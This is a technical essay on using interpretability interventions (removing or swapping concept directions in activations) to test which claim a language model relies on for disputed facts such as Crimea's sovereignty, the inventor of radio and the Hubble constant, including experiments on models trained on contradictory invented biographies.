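The person who draws up the list of claims can influence the result. Official statements are a better source for the list than news coverage, which often assumes its own side's claim without stating it. In the articles compared in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Russian state media describe the Kerch Strait Bridge, which links Crimea to Russia, through its technical specifications and construction milestones. Ukrainian state media describe it as leading to "illegally-annexed" territory. A tester could read many of the Russian articles without finding any statement of whose territory Crimea is.

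Li and colleagues offer a precedent for listing claims without choosing between them. Their table of disputed territories lists an average of 2.31 claimants per territory. They took the disputes from an English Wikipedia article whose editors had already decided who counts as a claimant. Anyone reusing the table for a causal test should check it against what the parties say.

Leaving out a claim can distort the result, but the probabilities from step 4 can help the tester notice the omission. If "Elbrus" and "Hoverla" together have a probability of only 0.40, the model often gives another answer, and the tester should find out what it is. "Roman-Kosh", for example, could mean that the model treated Crimea as a separate country or that it overlooked the word "country".

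Names are harder to test. The J-lens works best for concepts that a single token can name, and the convenient token for the People's Republic of China is "China". But *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026) points out that calling the People's Republic "China" in a statement already takes a side, before any model answers. The easiest name to test may therefore be one that a party to the dispute rejects.

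Gurnee and colleagues offer a partial remedy by building vectors for longer names. They collected passages that stop just before the name would appear, averaged the model's activations at that point, and corrected for what all such passages have in common. Swapping the new vector for "Tchaikovsky" with the one for "Beethoven" changed the model's answer about the nationality of *Swan Lake*'s composer from Russian to German, whereas swapping the J-lens vectors of the two names' first fragments did not. In a comparison on 112 pairs, ordinary J-lens swaps became much less reliable as names grew longer, while swaps with the new vectors stayed reliable. The new method sometimes shows the final answer too early, among other flaws, so a tester would still need to check it on settled questions.

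Intervening on only one name for each country may also be too little. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) gave models pictures of national flags and asked two-step questions about the capital of each flag's country. Across 40 cases, interventions that covered more word forms of the country's name produced the predicted answer more often. A set of J-lens directions did better still, and the researchers excluded the final answer's tokens when selecting them. In the Crimea test, if the tester removes "Russia", "Russian" and "Россия" but only "Ukraine" on the other side, Russia's score may be higher merely because its list is longer. If "Elbrus" gets onto the Russian list, removing the list would suppress that answer directly.

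The lists should include English names even when the prompt is in Russian or Ukrainian. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers. Swapping these for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long".

### Writing the question

Just mentioning a concept can make it appear in the lens readings. Gurnee and colleagues found that this happened on most trials in two kinds of task, almost as often as when they told the model to concentrate on the concept. A prompt that begins "Russia and Ukraine both claim Crimea" would therefore make both countries easy to find in the readings, whether or not the model would otherwise have used either.

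Place names can also reveal the answer. Yang, Kassner and colleagues removed subjects like the University of Washington, whose country is easy to guess from the name. "The Autonomous Republic of Crimea" has a similar problem because it is Ukraine's official name for the region. Russia calls it the Republic of Crimea, and the plain word "Crimea" is neutral between the two.

The second hop needs more care because many facts about a country change with its borders. The highest mountain is a safe choice, but Russia's population depends on whether Crimea's is included. "The longest bridge in the country" would be worse, because the Kerch Strait Bridge is usually listed as Russia's longest and one end of it is in Crimea.

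A second hop can also have an answer associated with Crimea itself. People there pay in roubles, and a model could learn this without using a view about which country Crimea belongs to, so "the currency of the country that Crimea belongs to" would probably measure this association. Roman-Kosh does not cause this problem, because the tester can distinguish it from both Elbrus and Hoverla.

In step 3, the tester checks whether the model knows Russia's highest mountain. This resembles marking against an answer key, but both governments would accept the answer. The tester could also manage with only knowing which mountain the model names for each country, even if the model is wrong. If a model thinks that Russia's highest mountain is Belukha, then "Belukha" is the answer that shows whether it relied on Russia.

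The tester must also compare complete answers, because "Mount Elbrus" and "Mount Logan" begin with the same word and the probability of the next token can't distinguish them. For a fair comparison, the tester adds up the probabilities of all the usual names for each mountain.

### Removing a claim and scoring the change

To remove a concept, Gurnee and colleagues subtract the activation's component along the concept's J-lens vector. With rival claims, this can remove too much. Russia and Ukraine occur in similar texts, so their vectors probably overlap, and removing one concept would then remove part of the other.

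Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two vectors have length 1 and a cosine of 0.5, and that an activation contains 2 units of "Russia" and 4 of "Ukraine". The amount lying along the "Russia" vector is 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4, of which half comes from Ukraine. The tester can avoid this by using the same calculation as for a swap. With the vectors of all the candidates as the columns of *V*, the pseudoinverse gives a separate amount for each, *c* = *V*†*h*, and removing a candidate *b* means subtracting only its own amount:

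*h*′ = *h* − *c*(*b*) *v*(*b*)

Here, that takes away 2 units of "Russia" and leaves the 4 of "Ukraine".

The reliance score of a claim *b* is the resulting loss of probability:

R(*b*) = P(answer implied by *b*) − P(same answer after removing *b*)

This test adapts Liu and colleagues' measure by replacing the correct answer with the answer that each claim implies, which gives one score per claim. The table uses invented numbers to show how the scores might look for the Crimea question.

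| Intervention | Elbrus | Hoverla | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| remove "Russia" | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| remove "Ukraine" | 0.63 | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| remove an unrelated direction | 0.57 | 0.10 | 0.33 |

Russia scores 0.60 − 0.15 = 0.45. Removing an unrelated direction lowers "Elbrus" by only 0.03, so general damage explains little of the drop. Ukraine scores only 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.06, so the model relied mainly on Russia for this question.

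Ukraine could not have scored more than 0.10, because "Hoverla" started with a probability of only 0.10. Removing "Ukraine" cut that probability by 60%. The low score means that Ukraine contributed little to the model's output as a whole, but the model may still have used Ukraine on the rare occasions when it would have answered "Hoverla". The rise of "Hoverla" to 0.32 after the removal of "Russia" doesn't count towards Ukraine's score, since it shows what the model does when it can't take its usual route through "Russia".

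In a second invented case, "Elbrus" starts at 0.60 again but falls only to 0.58 when the tester removes "Russia". The score of 0.02 is no larger than the effect of the unrelated direction. If the same removal works on settled questions, the likely explanation is a shortcut from Crimea to Elbrus. Such a result wouldn't be unusual, since Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models still answered some chained questions after researchers removed the first fact.

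A single random direction is a weak control, because some directions affect the answer more than others. The tester should try many, each time subtracting a vector of the same length as in the real removal. Another useful control is to remove "Russia" while the model completes "The highest peak in the Caucasus is", since a model should be able to answer "Elbrus" there without first identifying a country. If the probability of "Elbrus" falls as much as it did in the Crimea question, the removal is probably suppressing "Elbrus" directly, and the score of 0.45 would not be evidence about the claim.

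### Why a successful swap is not enough

Suppose the tester swaps "Russia" for "Ukraine" and the model answers "Hoverla". This shows that later layers can take a country from this part of the activation and look up its highest mountain. It doesn't show which country they used before the swap, or that the model was already considering Ukraine's claim. Swapping "Russia" for "Canada" would probably give "Mount Logan", and nobody would conclude from that answer that the model had considered placing Crimea in Canada.

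A swap may not prove that the model relied on the country being replaced. If the model originally reached "Elbrus" through a shortcut that didn't use the country, inserting a strong "Canada" signal could create a new path to "Mount Logan" that overrides the shortcut. Removal adds no new country, so it can't create a new path in this way.

*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), which studies models that reason in vectors instead of written words, distinguishes whether a step is necessary for the answer from how much of the computation is sufficient to produce it. Removing "Russia" tests whether it was necessary for "Elbrus", and the reliance score measures this kind of necessity. Inserting "Ukraine" tests whether it is sufficient for "Hoverla".

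An easier test would put the claim into the prompt: "Given that Crimea belongs to Ukraine, the highest mountain in its country is". This has the same weakness, since almost any competent model would follow the premise. It may also exaggerate the effect. When Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane edited a model's written steps, the answer changed as predicted in 88.2% of cases. On matched items, editing the steps produced the predicted change 11.4 percentage points more often than patching the activations did.

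Swaps are still useful for checking the test setup. If swapping "Russia" for Canada, Japan and Brazil produces the expected mountain each time, the tester has evidently found a place where the model reads the country. The swap formula exchanges the two amounts, so on any one prompt, swapping Russia for Ukraine is the same operation as swapping Ukraine for Russia. To test both directions, the tester needs one prompt on which the model starts from Russia and another on which it starts from Ukraine.

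### Calibrating each claim separately

The lens may detect one country better than another. Gurnee and colleagues attribute some of their failed swaps to concepts that don't match any single-token vector. If the lens captured "Russia" well and "Ukraine" poorly, removing "Ukraine" would have little effect even in a model that relied on Ukraine, so the tester would report reliance on Russia too often.

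The remedy is to measure how well each removal works on questions where the bridge isn't in doubt. For Russia, the tester could ask for the highest mountain in the country that Kazan or Omsk belongs to. For Ukraine, suitable cities include Poltava and Vinnytsia. Lviv would be riskier because it is fairly close to the Carpathians, and travel pages may mention it together with Hoverla.

Crimea also supplies two calibration questions, one about "the country that administers Crimea" and one about "the country that most states recognise as sovereign over Crimea". The answers are hardly disputed, so a well-informed model's intermediate step should be Russia for the first and Ukraine for the second. These questions keep the subject the same and provide the two starting points that the swaps need.

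The calibration can then go into the score. In the formula that Liu and colleagues propose, the route through a country contributes a product of probabilities, and removing the country should delete that part. If *s*(*b*) is the share of the country's effect that the removal catches, then roughly

R(*b*) ≈ P(hops) × P(*b* | Crimea) × P(answer | *b*) × *s*(*b*)

For a settled place such as Kazan, P(*b* | place) is close to 1. The score on settled questions, R₀(*b*), is therefore about P(hops) × P(answer | *b*) × *s*(*b*), and dividing one by the other leaves

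R(*b*) / R₀(*b*) ≈ P(*b* | Crimea)

This adjustment corrects for weak equipment and for uneven recall of the second hop, as when a model recalls Elbrus more reliably than Hoverla. In the invented example, suppose that removing "Russia" lowers "Elbrus" by 0.75 on average in the settled questions, while removing "Ukraine" lowers "Hoverla" by only 0.40. The adjusted scores are 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.60 for Russia and 0.06 / 0.40 = 0.15 for Ukraine. Russia's score is still higher, but by a factor of 4 instead of the 7.5 given by the raw scores.

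The adjustment assumes that P(hops), the weight of the two-step route, is the same for Crimea as for Kazan. Crimea is in the news much more, so the model may use shortcuts more often in questions about it. That would lower both adjusted scores by the same factor, so the comparison between the countries would still hold. Very small calibration scores are a bigger problem, because dividing by them magnifies noise. If removing "Ukraine" lowers "Hoverla" by only 0.03 in questions about Poltava, the tester should stop rather than divide by 0.03.

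Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane calibrated their results more simply. They also patched the underlying fact in the prompt, which changed the answer as predicted in 83% of cases. Their 76.9% for written steps looks much better compared with this practical ceiling of 83% than with 100%.

### What the tester can report

| Report | Pattern | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| one claim | Removing one candidate sharply lowers its own answer, and the other removals do little | whether the pattern holds across wordings |
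| a mixture | Removing either candidate lowers that candidate's answer | whether individual wordings are mixed, or only the average |
| a shortcut | No removal lowers the leading answer, though the same removals work on settled questions | whether a second route is covering for the first |
| a refusal or hedge | The model declines, gives both answers or says that the matter is disputed | what it does when the format allows only one answer |
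| no verdict | Calibration fails, unrelated removals do as much damage, or the model doesn't know a second hop | whether other names or another second hop would work |

The tester should set the thresholds before running the test. Otherwise, someone who dislikes the result can decide afterwards that 0.06 is enough to count as a mixture.

An average over many wordings can look like a mixture even when most of the wordings give a clear result. Gurnee and colleagues blended the input vectors of two countries and placed the blend in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", using sixteen pairs of countries and forty sentences. In the early layers, the activation reflected the proportions of the blend. From about 38% of the way through the layers, it was usually close to one country or the other. Even for the most ambiguous blend, it tended to be close to one country in some sentences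 and to the other country in others. If a disputed fact behaves like these artificial blends, which it may not, a tester could average forty wordings of the Crimea question, find equal scores and report a mixture, although hardly any single wording produced one.

If a model refuses to answer, the tester cannot tell which claim it would have used. The tester can set the question as a fill-in-the-blank exercise with an instruction to give only the answer, as Yang, Kassner and colleagues did to stop chat models from writing out their reasoning. Any reliance found this way applies to the forced answer, and the tester should also report that the model declined when it was free to. If the model names a country before the mountain, it has stated the intermediate claim, and the tester should record that case separately from the hidden ones.

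Testers will probably often have to report "no verdict", particularly for parties with long names or little-known geography. Reporting it matters for fairness as well as accuracy. A tester who treated every weak reading of Ukraine as a sign that the model preferred Russia would be biased against whichever country the equipment handled worse.

### Why the truth of the claim doesn't affect the result

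The scores depend on the model, the prompts, the list of claims with their names, and the answer that each claim implies. The thresholds then turn the scores into a report. The tester never enters which country Crimea belongs to. If an international court ruled on the question tomorrow, a model trained last month would still have the same weights, and the test would produce the same scores. Text written about the ruling might well influence later models, and the same test could then produce different scores for them.

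This makes one kind of bias easy to check for. The tester can swap Russia and Ukraine, and their mountains, throughout the code and rerun it on the same model. Only the order of the rows should change. A Ukrainian and a Russian tester could each do this with the other's code.

The check wouldn't catch every unfair choice. Even if the code treated both countries alike, a tester could bias the prompts by picking only wordings on which a model tends to go through Russia, or by including an official name that one side rejects. The parties, or people who know their positions, could each propose names and wordings before the test, and the tester could run all of them and publish the scores separately. The tester should report if the result changes with the names. The parties don't need to agree about Crimea, but they do need to agree on the second hop and on the rule for reading the scores, and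 a party that expects to dislike the result may refuse.

The result is also weaker evidence of the model's position than a party to the dispute might want. Gurnee and colleagues describe the lens as treating an activation's contents as a collection of separate concepts, so finding "Russia" doesn't settle which sense of "belongs to" the model used. A score of 0.45 shows that, for this wording, removing "Russia" lowered the probability of "Elbrus" from 0.60 to 0.15. It doesn't show that the model thinks Crimea is Russian, let alone that it approves of the annexation. A person can use a Russian postcode to send a letter to Simferopol without endorsing the border it implies.

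## Which political, historical and scientific disputes can be tested

The Crimea question suits the test unusually well. The two claimants have short names, and nobody disputes which mountain is the highest in either country. Other disputes can be unsuitable before the tester touches an activation, because nobody can write the right kind of question about them. A suitable question needs

- a few candidates that a model could represent separately, such as countries or people, because the tester removes them one at a time
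- a different answer for each candidate
- a second hop on which the parties agree
- little direct association between the subject and any of the answers.

It is easy to overlook when both sides of a dispute lead to the same answer. The dates when Ukraine and Russia became members of the United Nations are undisputed, for example, but both are 1945, because Russia continued the Soviet Union's membership. A question about the year would therefore not show which country the model used.

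Choosing places with little direct association can also make it harder to find a model that knows the subject. Obscure places rarely appear in the same document as a famous mountain, but models know little about them. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* found its contested examples, Cape Plaka in Crimea and Loaita Cay in the Spratly Islands, while auditing the three hardest of its seven levels of questions. On the hardest level, the median model answers about 8% of questions correctly and the best models 22–28%. A model that assigns Loaita Cay to Vietnam may be guessing. The tester can check by asking about undisputed islands that are equally obscure. If the model can't place those, its answer about the cay isn't evidence of which side of the dispute it relies on.

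### Choosing a second hop for a territory

Researchers often use capitals as the second hop. *Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) has a large set of two-hop questions drawn from Wikidata, 18,893 of which use a country as the bridge. Its sample question asks for the capital of Stephen Harper's country of citizenship. The dataset includes the usual check for guessing, a version of each question without the subject, but this would miss a model that links Harper directly to Ottawa. It could learn that link because Harper governed Canada from Ottawa for almost ten years, so many documents mention him and the city together.

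Capitals make worse test questions for a disputed territory. Journalists use "Moscow" and "Kyiv" to mean the two governments, so almost any news report about Crimea links it to both cities. A model could complete "The capital of the country that Crimea belongs to is" from those links alone. Crimea also has a regional capital, Simferopol, which a model may give instead if it overlooks the words "the country that".

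Other currencies pose the same problem as the rouble in Crimea. Shops in Kyrenia, in the north of Cyprus, take Turkish lira, but the Republic of Cyprus, which claims the town, uses the euro. A model that answers "Turkish lira" may have assigned Kyrenia to the breakaway Turkish Republic of Northern Cyprus, or it may just have learned from travel guides that visitors pay in lira there.

The composer of the national anthem is a better second hop, because people rarely mention composers when they write about a disputed territory. For Crimea, the answers would be Mykhailo Verbytsky for Ukraine and Alexander Alexandrov for Russia.

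Sometimes the parties dispute the second hop as well. Both Israel and Syria claim the Golan Heights. If the Golan belongs to Syria, its country's capital is Damascus. If it belongs to Israel, Israel says the capital is Jerusalem, but many governments reject that and keep their embassies in or near Tel Aviv. A tester who listed only one of the two cities would be taking a side in this second dispute. Syria's claim leads to neither city, so the tester can add up the probabilities of "Jerusalem" and "Tel Aviv" and treat either answer as a sign that the model placed the Golan in Israel. The capital is still a poor second hop for the reasons above, but the dispute over Israel's capital doesn't make it worse.

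Gilgit, a town in the part of Kashmir that Pakistan administers and India claims, is harder to test. The question "What is the highest mountain in the country that Gilgit belongs to?" has the same answer, K2, under both countries' claims, because India's claim also covers the land around K2. Reference books usually give Kangchenjunga as India's highest mountain, but a model would give that answer only if it placed Gilgit in India while using a list of mountains that leaves out Gilgit's region. Asking who composed the country's national anthem avoids this problem because the answer doesn't depend on where the border lies. Rabindranath Tagore composed India's anthem, and Ahmed Chagla composed Pakistan's.

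### Who invented radio

The prompt "The birth year of the inventor of radio is" has at least three candidate bridges. Guglielmo Marconi, born in 1874, applied for a British patent on wireless telegraphy in 1896 and founded a company based on it. Alexander Popov, born in 1859, demonstrated a receiver in St Petersburg in 1895, and Russia celebrates the anniversary as Radio Day. Nikola Tesla was born in 1856, and his supporters in Serbia and the United States cite his patents and a 1943 US Supreme Court ruling against parts of a Marconi patent. All sides agree on the second hop, from each man to his birth year.

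The list of candidates for the inventor of radio is less certain. Many people in India credit Jagadish Chandra Bose, and Heinrich Hertz was the first to produce and detect radio waves. Tesla, Hertz, Bose and Popov were born in consecutive years from 1856 to 1859, so a model that used Popov but gave a birth year one year too early would seem to have used Bose. The tester could instead ask for the inventor's age at death, which was 63 for Marconi, 46 for Popov, 86 for Tesla, 78 for Bose and 36 for Hertz.

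Direct association is a bigger worry. Any biography of Marconi mentions both radio and 1874, so the question would fail the search for shared documents used by Yang, Kassner and colleagues. Adding a hop would help. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested models on questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" (radon). If "the inventor of radio" replaces "Tesla", the answer is europium for Marconi, palladium for Popov and radon for Tesla. Few documents probably connect radio with europium through Marconi's age, although a model might favour "radon" because it resembles "radio".

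The extra hop makes the question harder. In Redwood Research's tests, Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-hop questions right without writing out any steps, but only 34% of three-hop questions. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 31% to 7%. A tester who wants to rule out shortcuts this way would need a strong model, and might have to discard many questions because the model could not get from the inventor to the element.

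Removal is also harder to calibrate for people than for countries. A tester can measure how well removing "Russia" works by asking about dozens of Russian cities. A tester can describe Marconi indirectly in a few ways, such as the Italian who shared the 1909 Nobel Prize in Physics, but Popov in fewer that a model is likely to know. The obvious description of Tesla is the person a unit of magnetism is named after, but Tesla is also a car company, and removing "Tesla" from the activations could remove some information about the company too.

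As with "belongs to", part of the disagreement is about wording. A person might say that Marconi built the first commercial system and Popov gave the first public demonstration, and still not know which of them to call the inventor. The tester can ask about each achievement separately and compare the bridges. If the model uses Marconi for "the founder of the first wireless telegraph company" and Popov for "the inventor of radio", it distinguishes between the two descriptions. The prompt's language may also matter because the claims come from different national traditions, so the tester should score each language separately.

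### Causes and death tolls

Historians have argued for a century about what caused the First World War. Some place most of the responsibility on Germany's leaders, and others spread it across several governments, the alliances between them and the events of July 1914. A model that relies on the second view has no single intermediate concept to remove. It might represent "alliances", "mobilisation" and "Serbia" together, and removing any one of them might have little effect on its answer.

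The tester could ask for "the capital of the country most responsible for the First World War", since Germany, Austria-Hungary, Serbia and Russia have different capitals. But this wording assumes that one country was most responsible, which many of the historians deny. A model that would otherwise have attributed the war to several countries now has to pick one. If removing "Germany" makes "Berlin" less likely, the result shows how the model handled that assumption, not which explanation of the war it would otherwise have used.

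Disputes over death tolls are unsuitable for a different reason. Estimates of deaths in the famine that followed China's Great Leap Forward range from roughly 15 million to more than 45 million, with many values in between. Two historians who estimate 30 and 32 million may not disagree once they have stated their margins of error. Others count different things, such as all deaths above the normal rate or only deaths from hunger. The tester would have to group the estimates into candidates, and the choice of boundaries could decide the result. A threshold such as "more or fewer than 30 million" would make the boundary explicit, but half of all random guesses would then match the side the tester was looking for.

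### The Hubble constant

Estimates of some disputed numbers do fall into separate groups. One example is the Hubble constant, H₀, which measures how fast the universe is expanding. Astronomers who measure distances with stars and supernovae in other galaxies get about 73 km/s/Mpc, which means that galaxies recede 73 kilometres per second faster for every megaparsec (3.26 million light years) of distance. Those who start from the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light in the universe, and apply the standard model of cosmology get about 67.4. The usual margins of error are about 1 and 0.5 respectively, so the two ranges don't overlap.

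Dividing 1 by the constant gives the Hubble time, which is how long the expansion would have taken at today's rate. After converting the units, this is about 978/H₀ billion years:

978 / 73 ≈ 13.4 billion years

978 / 67.4 ≈ 14.5 billion years

This second hop is only arithmetic, so both groups would accept it. The answers are harder to interpret than they look, though, because some methods give a Hubble constant near 70, which implies a Hubble time of about 14.0 billion years. A model could also easily give 13.8 billion years, the best-known figure for the age of the universe. Reference works also quote a Hubble time of about 14.4 billion years, which a model may have memorised rather than calculated. It would be safer to ask for a less familiar result, such as the speed that Hubble's law gives for a galaxy 200 megaparsecs away. The answer is 14,600 km/s with the higher constant and 13,480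 km/s with the lower one.

Intervening on the bridge is the greater difficulty. The question about Tesla's age shows that models can use numbers as bridges, but "67.4" normally takes several tokens, which makes it awkward to handle with the Jacobian lens. Even single number words were hard to swap.

Part of the explanation may lie in how models encode numbers. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) describes the activation for a number *a* as a combination of the number itself and several repeating patterns:

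helix(*a*) = *C* [*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*₁), sin(2π*a*/*T*₁), …, cos(2π*a*/*T*ₖ), sin(2π*a*/*T*ₖ)]ᵀ

*C* is a matrix that places this list of values in the model's activations. Each pair of cosine and sine works like a clock hand that goes round once every *T* numbers, where the period *T* is 2, 5, 10 or 100. For 67 and 73, the hand with period 2 points the same way, because both are odd, and the hand with period 100 differs by only 6% of a turn. The hand with period 10 separates them better, because it depends on the last digit.

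If this description is right, 67 doesn't have its own direction, as "Russia" roughly does, but is represented by its values along directions that all numbers share. Removing those directions would damage the model's handling of 73 as much as its handling of 67, so if the model became less likely to answer "13,480", that would not show that it had relied on the lower value. The tester could instead change those values from the ones for 67 to the ones for 73, but such a swap is weaker evidence of reliance than a removal.

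Reading a number from a model's activations is easier than replacing it. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) fitted probes, small classifiers trained on activations, to every layer of six models. Probes built on repeating patterns could recover numbers from ordinary sentences and never did systematically worse than the alternatives. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found patterns with periods 2, 5 and 10 in several kinds of language model and in older word embeddings, but only some of these systems arranged the numbers so that a linear classifier could sort them by their remainder after division by the period. A tester can therefore find the pattern with period 10 in a model but be unable to use it to tell a 7 from a 3.

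*Beyond the Readout* (2026) replaced whole numbers and counted a success only if the model then wrote out every digit of the new number. It used Distributed Alignment Search, a method that learns from examples which part of an activation to exchange between two runs. It then exchanged only the 11 directions in that part that best matched the repeating patterns. This recovered 84% of the full effect in Llama3.1-8B, but only 23% in the newer Gemma4-12B-it. A tester therefore can't assume that these directions will be enough, and would have to learn the relevant part of the activation separately for each model.

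The method has to learn from examples with known answers. For the Hubble constant, these could be ordinary division problems or problems about invented planets and speeds, which would keep the dispute out of the training. The tester should then apply the trained method to the Hubble question without adjusting it. If the tester trained it directly on 73 and 13.4, the method might learn to insert the answer.

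### Disputes over definitions

The astronomers who argue over whether Pluto is a planet agree about its size, orbit and moons, but disagree about how to define a planet. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union decided that a planet must have cleared other bodies from the neighbourhood of its orbit, which Pluto has not done. Some planetary scientists prefer a definition based on whether a body is massive enough to be round, which Pluto is.

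A two-hop question about whether Pluto is a planet is easy to write. The answer to "The largest moon of the outermost planet in the Solar System is" is Triton if that planet is Neptune and Charon if it is Pluto. All sides agree on the moons, the names are short, and the tester could remove "Neptune" and "Pluto" as easily as two countries. The broader definition of a planet might also add Eris, which is more distant and has the moon Dysnomia.

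The test would show only which definition the model had used. An answer based on Neptune doesn't contradict any observation that Pluto's defenders accept. The tester can check whether the dispute is about definitions by stating the definition in the question. If the model answers Triton for "the outermost planet under the 2006 definition" but not for "the outermost round body that orbits the Sun directly", it can use either meaning, and the original question was ambiguous, like "the capital of Georgia". Adding a definition would not settle the Hubble dispute, because both groups are trying to measure the same thing.

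Some disputes are about both definitions and facts. Parties to a conflict may disagree about whether killings meet the legal definition of genocide, and also about the factual question of what the killers intended. A tester would need separate questions for the definition and the facts, and might find that only one of them has candidate answers that can be named.

### Databases that have already chosen

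When researchers need thousands of questions, they usually generate them from databases, which often list one country for each place. Someone building a benchmark (a standard set of questions with marked answers) can therefore take a side in a territorial dispute without noticing the dispute.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* is unusually open about how it handled contested places. Its audit found that Wikidata's entries for the country of these places consistently failed a comparison with other web sources. It either dropped the question, as with Loaita Cay, or kept it and accepted Wikidata's answer. Another filter removed about 15% of candidate questions because a smaller model had answered correctly and a larger one had not. On a disputed place, the larger model may have been trained on more of the other side's text. The filter would therefore tend to remove disputes in which larger models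 disagree with Wikidata and keep those in which every model agrees with it.

Natural Earth, a free collection of map data, instead places Crimea in Russia. Under its *Disputed boundaries policy*, borders follow actual control rather than legal title. *The problem of county borders in Natural Earth dataset* (2024), a critical blog post, traces Crimea's placement in Russia to version 4, from 2017. *How to move Crimea from Russia to Ukraine in maps with R* (2025), a mapping tutorial, shows that Crimea is one of the 14 separate shapes that make up Russia in the low-resolution file.

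A benchmark built on Wikidata would mark "Ukraine" as correct for Cape Plaka, while one built on Natural Earth's default file would mark "Russia" as correct, so the same answer from a model could be scored differently on the two benchmarks.

Each database answers a narrower question reasonably well. Natural Earth's default border shows who administers Crimea, and Wikidata's entry for Cape Plaka agrees with the country that most states recognise as sovereign. It is a mistake to treat either entry as the answer to "Which country does it belong to?", and Natural Earth's labels make that mistake easy. In the opinion piece *Why AI believes Crimea is Russian*, Dobrovolsky points out that the entry for Crimea has "Russia" in a field called SOVEREIGNT, next to the peninsula's Ukrainian regional code. Natural Earth defines a sovereign state largely by its power to govern territory, but someone who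 sees only the field could think it refers to legal title. National Geographic's *Map Policy* also puts actual control first, and warns that this may differ from what is official or legal.

Since version 5, released in December 2021, Natural Earth has also offered country borders for download as 31 governments see them. The American version puts Crimea in Ukraine. But according to the tutorial, these files exist only at the highest resolution, so anyone who wants a simpler map has to reassign Crimea by hand. Natural Earth's *Admin 0* page also offers about 100 disputed and breakaway areas as a separate download.

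A tester could compare the national versions. The Russian and Ukrainian files, for example, would give a list of places that the two governments assign differently, with a candidate claim from each side. However, the collection leaves out some parties to disputes. It has versions for China and Vietnam but not for the Philippines, which also claims Loaita Cay, and for Israel but not for Syria.

Dobrovolsky argues that the map data affects AI systems directly. He asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for an interactive map of Europe, and all three produced one with Crimea in Russia's colours. He takes this as a sign of what AI "believes", but a model that writes code to load Natural Earth's file gets its borders from the file, and its activations may not have represented Crimea as part of any country. The map is therefore not evidence of which country the same model would rely on if asked to name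 a mountain in the country Crimea belongs to.

His search of training text is more relevant. Among 34.1 million documents mentioning Crimea in C4, a collection of web pages used to train language models, he found almost 900,000 (2.61%) that tied it to a Russian address or the Russian name of the region. Only about 5% of these came from state media and related sites. The rest were ordinary pages such as hotel listings and weather forecasts. Text like this could teach a model the first hop, from Simferopol to Russia, even if it contains no argument that the city is Russian. The piece gives no matching figure for Ukrainian addresses in C4, so it doesn't show which country is linked to Crimea more often in the training text.

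The table assumes that the tester has written the answers for every candidate in advance and has not copied them from a single database.

| Type of dispute | Example | Does the test apply? | What can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty over a territory | Crimea, Golan Heights | Yes | Capitals and currencies have direct links to the place |
| Sovereignty where the second hop depends on the border | Gilgit and the highest mountain | Only with another second hop | Rival claims lead to the same answer |
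| Credit for an invention | Radio | Yes, with care | Missing candidates, shortcuts from biographies and few settled questions for calibration |
| A measurement with separate groups of results | Hubble constant | Partly | Numbers share directions, so the tester can't cleanly remove one |
| A quantity with a wide spread of estimates | Deaths in the Great Leap Forward famine | No | The tester has to invent the candidates |
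| Causes | First World War | No | There is no single bridge, and forcing one changes the question |
| Definitions | Pluto | It works, but doesn't test a disputed fact | The result shows which definition the model used |

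## Experiments on models trained on contradictory facts

Crimea suits the test, but nobody outside the developer knows exactly what a given model's training data contains about it. Dobrovolsky counted Russian addresses in one web collection, and commercial models train on far more than that. If the test indicates that a model relied on the claim that Crimea is in Russia, the tester can't check that result against the model's training data.

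Researchers can avoid this problem by making up a person, writing two biographies that contradict each other, and training a model on both. They then know how often each claim appeared in the training data and how it was worded. They don't need to know which claim is true, because the person doesn't exist.

### A thousand people with two biographies each

Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, invented 2,000 people and gave each a birthplace, a university, an employer and a few other details. They wrote a second biography for 1,000 of these people, with a different university or employer. In one version, Niels Cavalli studied at the University of Ukopnwm, and in the other at the University of Ohfgrgr. They made these names from random letters and discarded any that occurred in OpenWebText, a public collection that stands in for GPT-2's training text. They call the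 Ukopnwm biography the "ground truth", but this label is arbitrary and has no effect on what the model learned.

The researchers continued training four small open models, GPT-2 XL, Llama-3.2-1B, OPT-2.7B and Qwen3-4B, on all 3,000 biographies. The models have between 1.2 and 4 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Each model also had a twin that started from the same point but was trained on only the first biography of each person. The twin therefore learned that Cavalli went to Ukopnwm, and none of the biographies it was trained on contradicted this.

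The test prompt repeats the biography up to "University of" and the model completes it. Without any intervention, the models trained on both versions gave the second one for about half of the 1,000 people, from 486 in GPT-2 XL to 503 in Qwen3-4B. For these people, the researchers tried to change the answer back to the first version by activation patching. At the last token before the answer, they replaced the output of one layer's attention, which brings in information from other word positions.

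The replacement activations came from either the same model or the twin. Within the same model, they came from a prompt about another person who had gone to Ukopnwm and had only one biography, so the patch may carry over other facts about that person. Patching from the twin, which the researchers call cross-model activation patching, avoids this because both prompts are about Cavalli. They could test only one direction this way, since the twin had never learned the second version. Testing the other direction would require another twin trained on only the Ohfgrgr biography.

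They repeated the twin experiment on DynamicQA, a set of questions about real facts that are fixed, changing or disputed. The table shows the share of answers that changed to the first version at the layer that worked best. Layers are numbered from 0.

| Model | Same model, invented people | Twin, invented people | Twin, DynamicQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (48 layers) | 23.5% (layer 43) | 21.4% (layer 44) | 14.1% (layer 46) |
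| Llama-3.2-1B (16 layers) | 72.6% (layer 14) | 61.9% (layer 14) | 42.5% (layer 14) |
| OPT-2.7B (32 layers) | 64.9% (layer 28) | 66.5% (layer 28) | 30.3% (layer 28) |
| Qwen3-4B (36 layers) | 62.6% (layer 33) | 58.6% (layer 35) | 27.4% (layer 33) |

Each figure uses one layer for the whole set, so it is a stricter measure than the 66% for back-patching, where Biran and colleagues could choose different layers for each question.

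### Why real conflicts were harder to change

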